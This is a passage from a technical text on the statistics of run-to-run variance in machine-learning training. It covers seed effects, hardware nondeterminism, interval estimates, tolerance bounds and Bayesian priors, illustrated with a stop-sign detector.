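The squared differences from the overall average of 70 add up to 336. The row averages differ from 70 by −4, 0 and 4, and each covers three runs, so the initial weights account for 3 × (16 + 0 + 16) = 96, or 29% of the total. The same calculation for the columns gives 24, or 7%, for data order. The remaining 216, or 64%, comes from particular combinations of weights and data order. For example, weights 1 averaged 66 misses and order 2 was exactly average, so adding their effects gives an expected 66 misses for that pair, but the run had 60.

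A developer who fixed the data order and varied the initial weights would measure the effect of the weights plus the effect of particular combinations of weights and order. Together these account for (96 + 216)/336, or 93%, of the variance on average. Fixing the weights and varying the order would give 71%. The two figures add up to 164% because both include the effect of the combinations.

In a table of this size, chance differences between the row averages would account for 25% of the total on average, even if neither source had any effect of its own. The observed 29% is therefore almost no evidence that any set of initial weights is better than another. Because the developer trained each combination only once, the 64% also includes variation that neither seed controls, such as the effects of rounding. Training each combination twice would separate that variation from the rest of the 64%.

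### Initial weights and data order in BERT

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used a much larger crossed design to fine-tune BERT-Large on four language tasks. On three of the tasks, they ran every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task. On SST, the largest task, they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. Only the final layer, about 0.0006% of the network, had random initial weights.

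They compared the standard deviation across all runs with the average standard deviation among runs that had one seed in common.

| Task | All runs | Same initial weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

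Runs with the same initial weights varied nearly as much as runs with nothing in common, so initial weights alone did not determine the outcome. Squaring the standard deviations gives rough shares of the variance. On MRPC, initial weights alone account for about 10% and data order alone for about 6%, which leaves over 80% for the combination of the two and for anything the seeds did not control. On CoLA, the shares are about 21% and 12%. The shares for both factors are probably too high, because averaging standard deviations understates the variance that remains.

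On the three smaller tasks, some runs failed and did little better than always giving the most common answer, so the spread there partly reflects how often training fails. On SST the spread was only 0.28 percentage points. Independent errors on its 873 validation examples could produce a spread of about 0.74 points, so the SST spread may not reflect any real differences in quality between runs.

Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others. They compared the best and worst seeds on each task and found a significant difference in all eight comparisons, with p-values from 0.000002 to 0.033. But they picked the two extremes after seeing the results, and 25 seeds give 300 possible pairs. After the simplest correction for this, only two of the eight differences remain significant, those for initial weights on MRPC and data order on SST.

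Their stronger evidence is that one set of initial weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. If rankings on different tasks were unrelated, a given seed would do that well about once in 39,000 attempts, although here too they noticed the seed only after seeing the results. A few initializations may really be better for this kind of fine-tuning, but choosing one would remove only a small part of the variance.

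### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen offer an explanation of why combinations matter so much. They trained 100 models for each source of randomness, varying only that source. They also extended their one-weight experiment to 100 runs, each time changing the last binary digit of a randomly chosen weight. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Pictures on which two models disagree |
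|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| One binary digit of one weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |
| All the ordinary sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

Changing all four ordinary sources together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points. If they had separate effects that added up, it would have been about 0.47. Any change, however small, puts training on a different path, and further changes make little difference. Each source can produce nearly all the variance by itself, and holding one fixed removes almost none of it, so there is no useful way to say what share comes from initial weights.

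The timing of the change also mattered little. When Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting the seeds differ, the final models varied almost as much. The result held for a small language model and for 20 runs on ImageNet, where changing one digit gave a standard deviation of 0.09 points, compared with 0.10 for all sources together.

Changing a single bit at initialization sometimes produces less variance than changing all sources together. In a larger CIFAR-10 network, it produced about half as much. On handwritten digits, two models that initially differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of images after training, compared with 0.56% when everything changed. The length of training also matters. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan repeated the comparison with 4,000 runs per setting. With full training,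 varying one source gave as much variance as varying all three. After a single epoch, each source alone gave 25% to 40% less variance than all three, so their effects overlapped only partly.

Test-set noise could account for every figure in the table, because at 90% accuracy on 10,000 pictures, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.30 points. Equal spreads in accuracy therefore do not show that changing one digit makes a model better or worse. The disagreement rates, which are firmer evidence, show that changing one digit alters which pictures a model gets wrong as much as new initial weights do.

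### How a rounding difference grows

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the rounded result. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Two otherwise identical runs on a graphics processor can start to differ in this way.

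Each training step then either shrinks or enlarges the difference between two runs. For a single weight *w*, a step moves it downhill on the training error *L*:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *ηL*′(*w*ₜ)

where *η* is the step size and *L*′ the slope. If a second run starts a tiny distance *δ* away, the slope there differs by about *hδ*, where *h* is the curvature of the error. After one step the distance is therefore

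*δ*ₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − *ηh*) *δ*ₜ

In a valley, *h* is positive, and a moderate step size brings the two runs closer together. Near the top of a ridge, *h* is negative, so the factor exceeds 1 and the runs move apart. The training error of a single-layer network has no ridges, which is why Summers and Dinneen found that changing a digit had almost no effect in such a network. A deep network's training error has many ridges, and with thousands of weights, the runs can separate even if the difference between them grows in only a few directions.

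The changed digit altered a weight by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In Summers and Dinneen's setting, three epochs took about 294 steps, and constant growth of 7.6% per step would bring that difference to order 1 in that time. The actual rate varies from step to step, but the calculation shows that the large early gap they observed can arise without a dramatic event in training.

### What controlling the hardware costs

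In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated the randomness that developers choose, such as shuffling, from the randomness that comes from their tools. They trained ten models (five on ImageNet) for each combination of network, graphics processor and type of randomness. On a V100 processor, the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier had a standard deviation of 0.10 points with both types of randomness, 0.10 with only the chosen randomness and 0.05 with only the randomness from tools.

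These figures come from too few runs to be reliable. On another processor, a small network appeared to vary more with one type of randomness (0.85 points) than with both (0.64), probably by chance. The safer conclusion is that tool noise alone produces about as much spread as the chosen randomness. Zhuang and colleagues therefore argue that controlling only some of the sources is not worth the effort, which agrees with Summers and Dinneen's result.

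They also found that accuracy varied more for individual classes than overall. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, results varied most for men and for older people, the groups with the fewest positive examples. Some of this variation may be test noise, because small groups give noisier measurements.

Pham and colleagues (2020) had examined the effect of software, but on a single machine, according to Zhuang and colleagues. Bouthillier and colleagues found that results varied with the graphics processor and the version of PyTorch, a common training library, so they had to fix both. Even then, they could not make the pixel-labelling pipeline repeat exactly, so they trained it 200 times with every seed fixed to measure the remaining variation.

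Deterministic routines can slow training by far more than the 15% in Summers and Dinneen's setting. Zhuang and colleagues found that the slowdown depends heavily on the network and the processor, and in the worst case training took more than eight times as long. They call deterministic tools critical for safety, and such tools do help an investigator who needs to recreate a particular model, for instance after an accident. But the tools don't make a model better, and they make it repeatable only as long as nothing changes. If a developer adds a few photographs of snow and retrains, the new data will change which signs the detector misses about as much as a new seed would, even with every other source of variation under control.

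### Five training seeds and five generation seeds

Most of these experiments used small networks. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied both the training seed and the generation seed for an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained five models with different seeds on each of two datasets. One had 7.94 million images, 1.2% of which an automatic classifier judged unsafe, and the other left those images out. Each model then generated 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, which fix the random choices made during generation, and the classifier counted the unsafe images.

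With the unfiltered data, the unsafe rate averaged 21.8% and hardly depended on the training seed, which accounted for 6% of the variance. With the filtered data, the average was 17.7%, the standard deviation was four times as large, and the training seed accounted for the largest share of the variance. Friedrich and colleagues report that share as 54.5%, but they inflated it by dividing the variance of the five averages by the total variance. The method used for the stop-sign table attributes 45% to the training seed, 19% to the generation seed and 35% to the rest. Chance alone would give each seed about 17%, so only the training seed clearly mattered.

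The published figures probably contain an error. In both tables, the row for the first training seed is identical to the column for the first generation seed, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Without that row and column, the training seed's share is 54% for the filtered data and 5% for the unfiltered data, so the contrast remains.

The study also illustrates the problem of correlated runs. Its 95% interval for the filtered data, 16.7% to 18.8%, treats 25 measurements as independent although they come from only five trained models. Using the five models' averages gives a wider interval, about 15.2% to 20.2%. This is still below the interval for the unfiltered data, so the results still support the conclusion that filtering helps.

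Two pipelines that differed only in about 1% of their training images thus had very different sensitivity to the seed. The shares of variance measured on one pipeline may not hold even for a very similar one, so the stop-sign developer cannot assume that published shares apply. A seed's result may also not carry over to other hardware. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained two of the filtered models on newer processors, the unsafe rates were 15.62% and 15.60% on a sample of the prompts, whereas models with the same two seeds had averaged 17.2% and 14.5% in the crossed table.

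### Measuring the shares for one component

Before measuring variance, the stop-sign developer has to decide which sources of variance will change in future. If the manufacturer will retrain every year on new photographs with the same settings and machines, the developer needs to measure the effect of new data but not of a new hyperparameter search. If the manufacturer rents whatever processors are available, the experiment should vary the hardware too.

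Training data and test data need to be treated separately. The developer could assemble five training sets from different drives, train six models on each with new seeds, and test all 30 models on the same signs, none of which appear in any training set. The developer doesn't need to reuse the six seeds on every training set if, as Summers and Dinneen's results suggest, a seed's effect does not carry over to other data.

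Suppose six models are trained on each of five training sets, and the number of signs missed by models trained on the same set has a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25. Seeds alone would then give each six-model average a variance of 25/6, or about 4.2. If the five averages have a variance of 9, the training data account for the other 4.8, a standard deviation of about 2.2 signs. This estimate is rough because it uses only five training sets. A few more runs with every seed fixed would show how much variation comes from the hardware.

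The developer would have to repeat the calculation for snow-covered signs, because a source that contributes little variance overall may account for most of it in snow. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the seed made little difference to how well classifiers handled ordinary photographs but a large difference on pixelated ones. The test set has only 60 snow-covered signs, so noise would hide all but the largest effects, and the developer would need to photograph more of these signs before training more models.

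## How many training runs are needed, and which interval to report

The number of training runs needed depends on the claim being made about the pipeline, and thirty can be plenty for one claim but far too few for another. A developer may want to state how well the pipeline performs on average, whether it beats an older pipeline, how much its runs vary, or how often a run turns out badly. The usual calculations treat the runs as independent draws from one fixed pipeline, so they cover only the sources of variation that the developer lets vary between runs.

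### The average of the runs

Let *x̄* be the mean score of *k* runs and *s* their measured standard deviation. The standard 95% confidence interval for the pipeline's true mean is

*x̄* ± *t* × *s*/√*k*

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With very many runs *t* is 1.96. With few runs *s* is itself uncertain, and *t* is larger to make up for it: 2.05 for 30 runs, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five.

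Suppose the stop-sign detectors find 96.5% of signs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points. Five runs then give an interval of 96.5% ± 0.81 points, and thirty runs give ± 0.24 points. An interval of ± 0.1 points would take about 165 runs.

Some researchers use 1.96 to calculate 95% intervals however few runs they have. Sun and colleagues do this for their microrobot policies, with ten runs per setting and five in a sensitivity check. If scores follow a normal distribution, such an interval contains the true mean about 92% of the time with ten runs and 88% with five. Sun and colleagues also calculated bootstrap intervals from the ten runs, and took the close agreement as a sign that the method made no difference. But the two kinds of interval agree because both are a little too narrow. Resampling ten scores reproduces their measured spread, slightly reduced, without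 allowing for error in that spread.

Jordan and colleagues measured how often bootstrap intervals miss the true average. They ran eight reinforcement-learning algorithms about 334,000 times each in 14 simple environments, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then computed 95% intervals from small sets of those runs. It took 10, 50 or 100 runs per algorithm and environment for the intervals to contain the true average 95% of the time, depending on how the researchers weighted the environments and scaled the scores. They advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs.

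That threshold may be too strict for a single component. Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all the algorithms to be right at once, so they left out only about the outermost 0.04% of the resampled averages, and small samples estimate such extremes badly. A developer who needs one interval for one pipeline has an easier task. But if 1% of runs fail completely, a set of 30 will contain no failure 74% of the time, and the interval for the mean will then not reflect such failures.

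### Comparing two averages

A manufacturer that revises its pipeline may want to show that the new version is better. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to plan such a comparison. They recommend Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*k* + *s*₂²/*k*)

A difference is statistically significant when *t* exceeds a threshold that two equal pipelines would exceed only 5% of the time. A power analysis calculates the chance that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. That chance grows with *k* because a larger *k* shrinks the standard error.

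As an example, Colas and colleagues compare two versions of an algorithm called DDPG on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. In a pilot study with five runs each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant (p = 0.1). If the true difference were as large as the measured one, a test with five runs of each version would have a 51% chance of missing it, and a test with ten runs of each would have a 19% chance. When the researchers ran each version ten times, the difference was significant.

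Those two percentages are slightly too favourable. They apply to a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in one direction only, while the p-value of 0.1 corresponds to a two-sided test. For a two-sided test, the same method gives about 68% and 31%, and it takes 13 runs of each version to bring the risk below 20%.

The pilot study is another weak point, because the calculation depends on standard deviations from only a few runs. In the ten-run experiment, the second version's standard deviation was 1,454, up from 990. With five normally distributed scores, the measured standard deviation is on average 6% too low, and about one time in six it is at least 40% too low. A researcher needs 17 runs of each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations. If the pilot's standard deviations were 40% too low, the calculation would suggest seven runs, and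 the researcher would miss the difference more than half the time. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula gives.

They also checked for false alarms by comparing DDPG with itself. A comparison of five runs against five gave a p-value of 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them at random. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test reported a difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test only slightly more often than the intended 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

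### How often one pipeline beats another

With enough runs, a developer can show that two pipelines have different average scores even when the difference is too small to matter. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* therefore recommends estimating the probability that a run of pipeline A scores higher than a run of pipeline B. This probability is 50% for equal pipelines, and the paper treats 75% as a meaningful improvement. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, 75% corresponds to a difference in averages of 0.95 standard deviations.

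Noether (1987), in *Sample Size Determination for Some Common Nonparametric Tests*, gives a formula for the number of runs. Suppose the developer trains *k* models with each pipeline, compares every A model with every B model, and calculates the share of comparisons that A wins. If the pipelines are equal, that share averages ½ and has a variance of about 1/(6*k*). For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer should report an improvement only if the share exceeds ½ + 1.645/√(6*k*). To detect a true probability *γ* in 95% of experiments, *γ* has to lie another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold. Solving for *k* gives

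*k* = (1.645 + 1.645)² / (6(*γ* − ½)²)

For *γ* = 75% this is 28.9, so the developer needs 29 runs of each pipeline. Accepting a 20% risk of missing the improvement reduces the number to 17. Detecting a probability of 60% at the original risk would take 181 runs.

It is safer to treat 29 runs as a minimum. In simulations with 50 runs per algorithm, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that its own rule still missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing one run of each algorithm missed about 75%, and comparing averages against a threshold based on typical published gains missed about 90%.

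### The spread between runs

A developer who reports a standard deviation should give an interval for it too, though few do. For normally distributed scores, (*k* − 1)*s*²/*σ*² follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *σ* is the true standard deviation. The 95% interval for *σ* therefore runs from

*s*√((*k* − 1)/*χ*²₀.₉₇₅) to *s*√((*k* − 1)/*χ*²₀.₀₂₅)

where the two *χ*² values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of that distribution.

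With five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With 30 runs the range is 0.80 to 1.34, and getting within about 10% takes roughly 200 runs. Suppose the number of missed signs has a measured standard deviation of 8 across five detectors. The true value could then be anywhere from 4.8 to 23 signs. That range includes 5 signs, the standard deviation that independent errors alone produced in the earlier example, so five runs could not show whether the detectors really differ. If 30 runs gave the same measured value, the range would be 6.4 to 10.8 signs, and the developer could conclude that they do.

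These intervals are more sensitive to the assumption of a normal distribution than intervals for a mean are. If an occasional run fails badly, the true uncertainty about the spread is larger than the formula indicates.

### How often a run turns out badly

For a safety case, the most useful figure may be the share of runs that miss a requirement. Suppose that share is *q*. The chance that *k* independent runs all pass is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The largest *q* that the result does not rule out, with 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

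*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

The formula is the same as for one detector that misses none of *k* signs, except that each trial is a whole training run. Five passes out of five are compatible with a pipeline in which 45% of runs fail. The table compares this bound with the intervals for the mean and the spread.

| Runs | Margin of the 95% interval for the mean | True standard deviation, relative to the measured one | Share of runs that could fail, if none did |
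|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 1.24*s* | 0.60 to 2.87 | 45% |
| 10 | ± 0.72*s* | 0.69 to 1.83 | 26% |
| 30 | ± 0.37*s* | 0.80 to 1.34 | 9.5% |
| 59 | ± 0.26*s* | 0.85 to 1.22 | 5% |
| 100 | ± 0.20*s* | 0.88 to 1.16 | 3% |
| 299 | ± 0.11*s* | 0.93 to 1.09 | 1% |

The row for 59 runs is well known in nuclear engineering. It comes from *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* (Wilks, 1941), which shows how many observations an engineer needs to set a tolerance bound, a limit that a stated share of all future cases will meet with stated confidence. The chance that 59 runs all land among the best 95% of possible runs is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So with just over 95% confidence, at least one of them is in the worst 5%, and at least 95% of all runs will do at least as well as the worst of the 59. This holds for any distribution of results.

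Reactor analysts simulate an accident, such as a loss of coolant, 59 times with randomly varied inputs, such as the reactor's power and the rate of heat transfer. They take the highest temperature that the fuel's metal casing reaches in any run. If that is below the legal limit, which US rules have long set at 1,204 °C, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such accidents would stay below the limit. To make the same claim using the second-highest temperature, which is less sensitive to one extreme run, they need 93 runs.

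The method transfers well to training in one respect, because the developer draws the seeds and knows that they are random, whereas the nuclear analyst has to assume how the uncertain inputs vary. But the developer has to fix the number of runs in advance and count them all. Replacing a failed run, or adding runs until the worst score looks acceptable, invalidates the confidence level. The bound also applies only to scores on one test set, which may be unusually easy.

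Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to training seeds in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. They trained agents in two simulated settings. In one, a patient begins a permanent recovery after the agent visits certain gene sites in a hidden order. In the other, the agent has to avoid a pattern of traffic signals that permanently worsens congestion. With their method, all 50 runs produced an agent that usually brought about the recovery, and no run produced one that usually set off the congestion.

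They report Wilson intervals for the probability that a new seed would give the same outcome. A Wilson interval contains every probability *p* for which the observed share *p̂* is within 1.96 standard errors:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*)

When all *k* runs succeed, *p̂* is 1 and the lower limit simplifies to *k*/(*k* + 3.84). For 50 runs the limit is 92.9%, so the chance that a new seed produces an agent that usually causes congestion could still be as high as 7.1%. The one-sided formula used for the table would give 5.8%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

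The same study shows why the mean is not enough. A simpler agent, with no information about the hidden order, had an average return of 32.0 in the patient setting. Its 50 runs were split between a dense group with low returns and a wide scatter with higher ones, and only half of the 50 usually reached the recovery. Another agent was unstable even late in training. In 39 of its 50 runs, the share of test episodes that reached the recovery fell from at least 90% to 20% or less at some point in the last 20 evaluations. For such a pipeline, the number of failed runs depends on when training stops, so the developer has to fix the stopping rule and the definition of failure before training starts.

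Suppose that three of the 30 stop-sign detectors score below 95%. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the pipeline's failure rate is about 2% to 27%, so the pipeline could plausibly fail as rarely as once in 50 runs or as often as once in four. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower (3.5% to 25.6%), but it can fall short of its stated confidence for some failure rates, so the exact interval suits a safety case better. To claim a failure rate of at most 5% while allowing for three failures, the developer would need to plan 153 runs.

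Some of the three failures may also be due to chance in which signs the test set contains. A detector that truly finds 95.3% of signs would score below 95% on about a quarter of test sets with 2,000 signs. Better test data would make the failure count more accurate, which more training runs cannot do.

### Repeated splits of one dataset

When models are trained on repeated random splits of the same data, their scores are not independent, though a developer with limited data may treat them as if they were. If each split uses 90% of the photographs for training, any two training sets share about 90% of their photographs, and the test sets overlap too.

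Nadeau and Bengio (2000), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. If the scores from any two of *J* splits have correlation *ρ* and a single score has variance *σ*², the average has variance *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*J*, as with runs that share one hyperparameter search. The measured variance *s*² is too small, because scores that move together differ less from one another. On average it equals only (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². Combining the two expressions gives

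Var(average) = (1/*J* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) *s*²

The scores do not reveal *ρ*, so Nadeau and Bengio substitute the share of the data used for testing. The second term then becomes the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set:

Var(average) ≈ (1/*J* + *n*ₜₑₛₜ/*n*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ) *s*²

With 30 splits into 90% training and 10% test data, the bracket is 1/30 + 1/9, and the standard error is about 2.1 times the naive one. The second term stays at 1/9 however many splits the developer uses, so a thousand splits give a less precise estimate than ten independent runs would. The substitute for *ρ* is a rule of thumb, and the true correlation may be higher or lower.

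Cross-validation avoids overlapping test sets but not the underlying problem. The developer divides the data into *K* parts and trains *K* models, each tested on the part left out of its training. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved the result that gives their paper its title, *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. With *n* examples in parts of *m*, the variance of the overall error rate is

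(1/*n*)*σ*² + ((*m* − 1)/*n*)*ω* + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*)*γ*

In this formula, *σ*² is the variance of the error on one example, *ω* is the covariance between errors in the same part and *γ* is the covariance between errors in different parts. The developer can only average squares and products of the observed errors, which gives estimates of *σ*² + *μ*², *ω* + *μ*² and *γ* + *μ*², where *μ* is the unknown true error rate. The weights on these three averages must add up to zero to cancel *μ*², but the weights in the formula add up to one, so no combination gives an unbiased estimate of the formula's value for every possible source of data.

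An estimate can still be useful if the developer makes an assumption about the correlations, as Nadeau and Bengio do. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that cross-validation underestimates the variance in practice, and favors bootstrap samples.

### When full retraining is too expensive

For small models, even 299 runs can be practical. Sun and colleagues train a navigation policy in under ten minutes, so 299 policies would take about two days on one machine. If each run takes a week, 299 runs take almost six years of machine time. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reinforcement-learning experiments with one to five seeds would need at least 20 to 50 times as much computing to give reliable intervals. The developer of a very large model may be able to train it only once.

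The substitute that takes the least compute is to repeat only the last stage of training. Hawkins's developer starts from a network built for a truck, so the last stage is all the training that developer does, and the results apply as long as every future version starts from the same truck network. If the supplier replaces that network, thirty fine-tuning runs are little help in predicting what will happen, because they all started from the old one. A developer who also controls the first stage could repeat it two or three times and fine-tune each result several times, which would at least reveal a large effect from the first stage.

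Researchers can also copy a partly trained model and continue training each copy with a new seed. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, sharing the first tenth of training barely reduced the variation, but copying at that point also saves only a tenth of the compute. Copying later saves more compute but probably reduces the variation further, since Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found that training soon becomes less sensitive to small disturbances. To learn how an algorithm works when researchers can run it only once, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing training, changing one component, continuing for a short time, measuring the effect and returning to the saved state. This would not show how much finished models differ.

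The developer can also train many smaller versions of the model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of this kind for language models. It adds 45 training runs to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. Training followed a very similar course across seeds and sizes, but a few runs were clear outliers.

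This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about a large model from small ones, but ten seeds per size are few. Even if all ten runs at one size had gone well, up to 26% of runs at that size could still go badly. The largest model in the set is also about a thirtieth the size of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

Extrapolating the variance between runs from a smaller model to a larger one can fail badly. BERT-Large has only about three times as many parameters as BERT-Base, but in Keller Jordan's experiments the standard deviation of its true accuracy between runs was about ten times as large. A developer who had tested only BERT-Base would have expected BERT-Large to vary much less than it did.

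The speech recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues trained seem to show the opposite. On recordings from volunteers, the range of error rates across six runs of the smaller model was about three times as wide as the range across three runs of a model four times as large. Part of that gap arises because three scores usually cover only about two-thirds of the range of six. After allowing for this, the larger model's spread is a little under half the smaller one's, which could easily be chance with so few runs. There seems to be no general rule for how between-run variance changes with model size.

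A developer who uses small models to predict the full model's standard deviation could check the prediction by training the full model twice. If the predicted value is 0.2 points and the two full-size models differ by 2 points, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. But a small difference would confirm very little, because with only two runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 32 times the measured one.

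## What other training runs can show about the deployed model

A developer who trains a hundred detectors can describe the pipeline quite precisely, but only one goes into the car. The usual argument for considering the other 99 is that nobody knows the deployed detector's miss rate before testing, and detectors made in the same way are a sensible basis for a first guess. This responds to the objection that the other 99 are irrelevant to someone who wants evidence only about the frozen model.

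Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can accommodate both arguments. If the developer picks the deployed model at random, it is one draw from all the runs the pipeline could produce. The spread of true performance over those runs is then the prior distribution, which gives the probability of each level of performance before anyone tests the model. Direct tests then update the prior.

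### Updating a prior with 60 snow-covered signs

Let *r* be the share of snow-covered signs that the deployed detector would find in operation. A convenient prior for a share is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *r*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *r*)ᵇ⁻¹. If the detector finds *k* of *n* independent signs, the probability of that result is proportional to *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *k* in place of *b*. Its mean is

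estimate = (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior therefore counts for as much as *a* + *b* extra test signs, of which the detector found *a*. If the runs have a true mean *m* and a true standard deviation *τ*, the matching weight is

*a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*τ*² − 1

A uniform prior, with *a* = *b* = 1, treats every detection rate as equally likely and ignores the other runs. With 58 of 60 signs found, the estimate is again 95.2%, because this prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as Herd and colleagues usually do. A prior matched to the other runs changes the estimate. If their true detection rates in snow average 93% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate falls to 94.7%. If they average 97% with a standard deviation of 1 point, it rises to 96.9%.

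| Prior | Weight, in signs | Estimate after the test | Chance of meeting 95%, before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 95.2% | 5% | 59% |
| Mean 93%, spread 3 points | 71 | 94.7% | 28% | 48% |
| Mean 97%, spread 1 point | 290 | 96.9% | 96% | 97% |

The estimates are within about two points of each other, but the chance that the detector meets the 95% requirement ranges from 48% to 97%. In the last row, the direct test contributes almost nothing, so an assessor would need to ask how the developer knows the mean and spread of the other runs.

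The prior matters less as direct tests accumulate. If the model finds 580 of 600 signs, the three estimates are 96.5%, 96.3% and 96.8%. If it finds 5,800 of 6,000, they agree to within 0.1 percentage points.

Even a small direct test protects against a badly failed run. Suppose that 19 training runs in 20 produce a detector that finds 97% of snow-covered signs, and the rest produce one that finds only 85%. A bad detector would be about 85 times less likely than a good one to find exactly 58 of 60 signs. If the deployed detector gets that result, the chance that it is a bad one falls from 5% to about 0.06%.

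### How many direct tests the other runs are worth

The formula for *a* + *b* converts knowledge of a pipeline into an equivalent number of direct tests. It gives very different numbers for three pipelines that researchers have run many times.

| Pipeline and test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Equivalent direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary pictures | 94.42% | 0.033 points | about 480,000 |
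| D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50, pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points | about 270 |
| McCoy and colleagues' BERT, sentences with swapped words | 19% | 17 points | about 4 |

These figures assume that the developer knows the mean and spread exactly, and a beta distribution may fit the BERT scores poorly, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite both problems. Jordan's classifiers were so alike that testing one told you nearly as much about another as testing that other one directly. For BERT on swapped sentences, anyone who had tested the model on a few dozen examples could ignore the other 99 runs.

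A detector's accuracy may vary little between training runs on ordinary signs, as with Jordan's classifiers, but vary widely in snow, as with BERT. The developer would then learn most from other runs about ordinary signs, for which direct test data are already plentiful.

In practice, a developer who has photographs of snow-covered signs for testing the other detectors could test the deployed detector on them too. Direct results on 500 new signs would count for more than a prior equivalent to results on 71. Other training runs are more useful when the tests cannot be repeated on the deployed model. For example, each physical trial with a robot arm tests only one model, and a developer may have road records from earlier versions of a detector but none yet from the new one.

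### What can make the prior wrong

The most likely mistake is to score all the runs on the same 60 signs. If those signs happen to be easy, they inflate both the prior from the other runs and the deployed detector's own test score, so updating the prior with that score counts the same sampling error twice.

Extra runs add little in that case, as the larger test set from an earlier example shows. Every run missed the same 20 of the 2,000 signs, and half the runs missed each of another 100. Testing one detector gives a standard error of 0.41 percentage points. Averaging 30 equally good detectors on the same signs reduces it only to 0.33, because all their results depend on how many very difficult signs the test set contains. If each detector were tested on its own 2,000 signs, the standard error of the average would be 0.08.

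A prior based on few runs may also have the wrong weight. Suppose five runs have a mean of 97% and a measured standard deviation of 1 point, with no test noise. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 points, so the prior could be worth as many as 800 signs or as few as 34. With 30 runs, the range is still about 160 to 450 signs.

The prior also applies only to the pipeline that produced it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats thorough retraining of a machine-learning component as a significant update to an autonomous vehicle, one that may change the vehicle's failure rate. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, even removing about 1% of the training images quadrupled the standard deviation of an image generator's unsafe rate.

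### Deploying the best of thirty

The calculation assumed a model picked at random, but Hawkins's developer picks the best candidate. Suppose 30 detectors each have a true detection rate of 96.5%, so their scores on 2,000 signs differ only by luck. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring detector would score about 97.3% on those signs, but about 96.5% on new ones.

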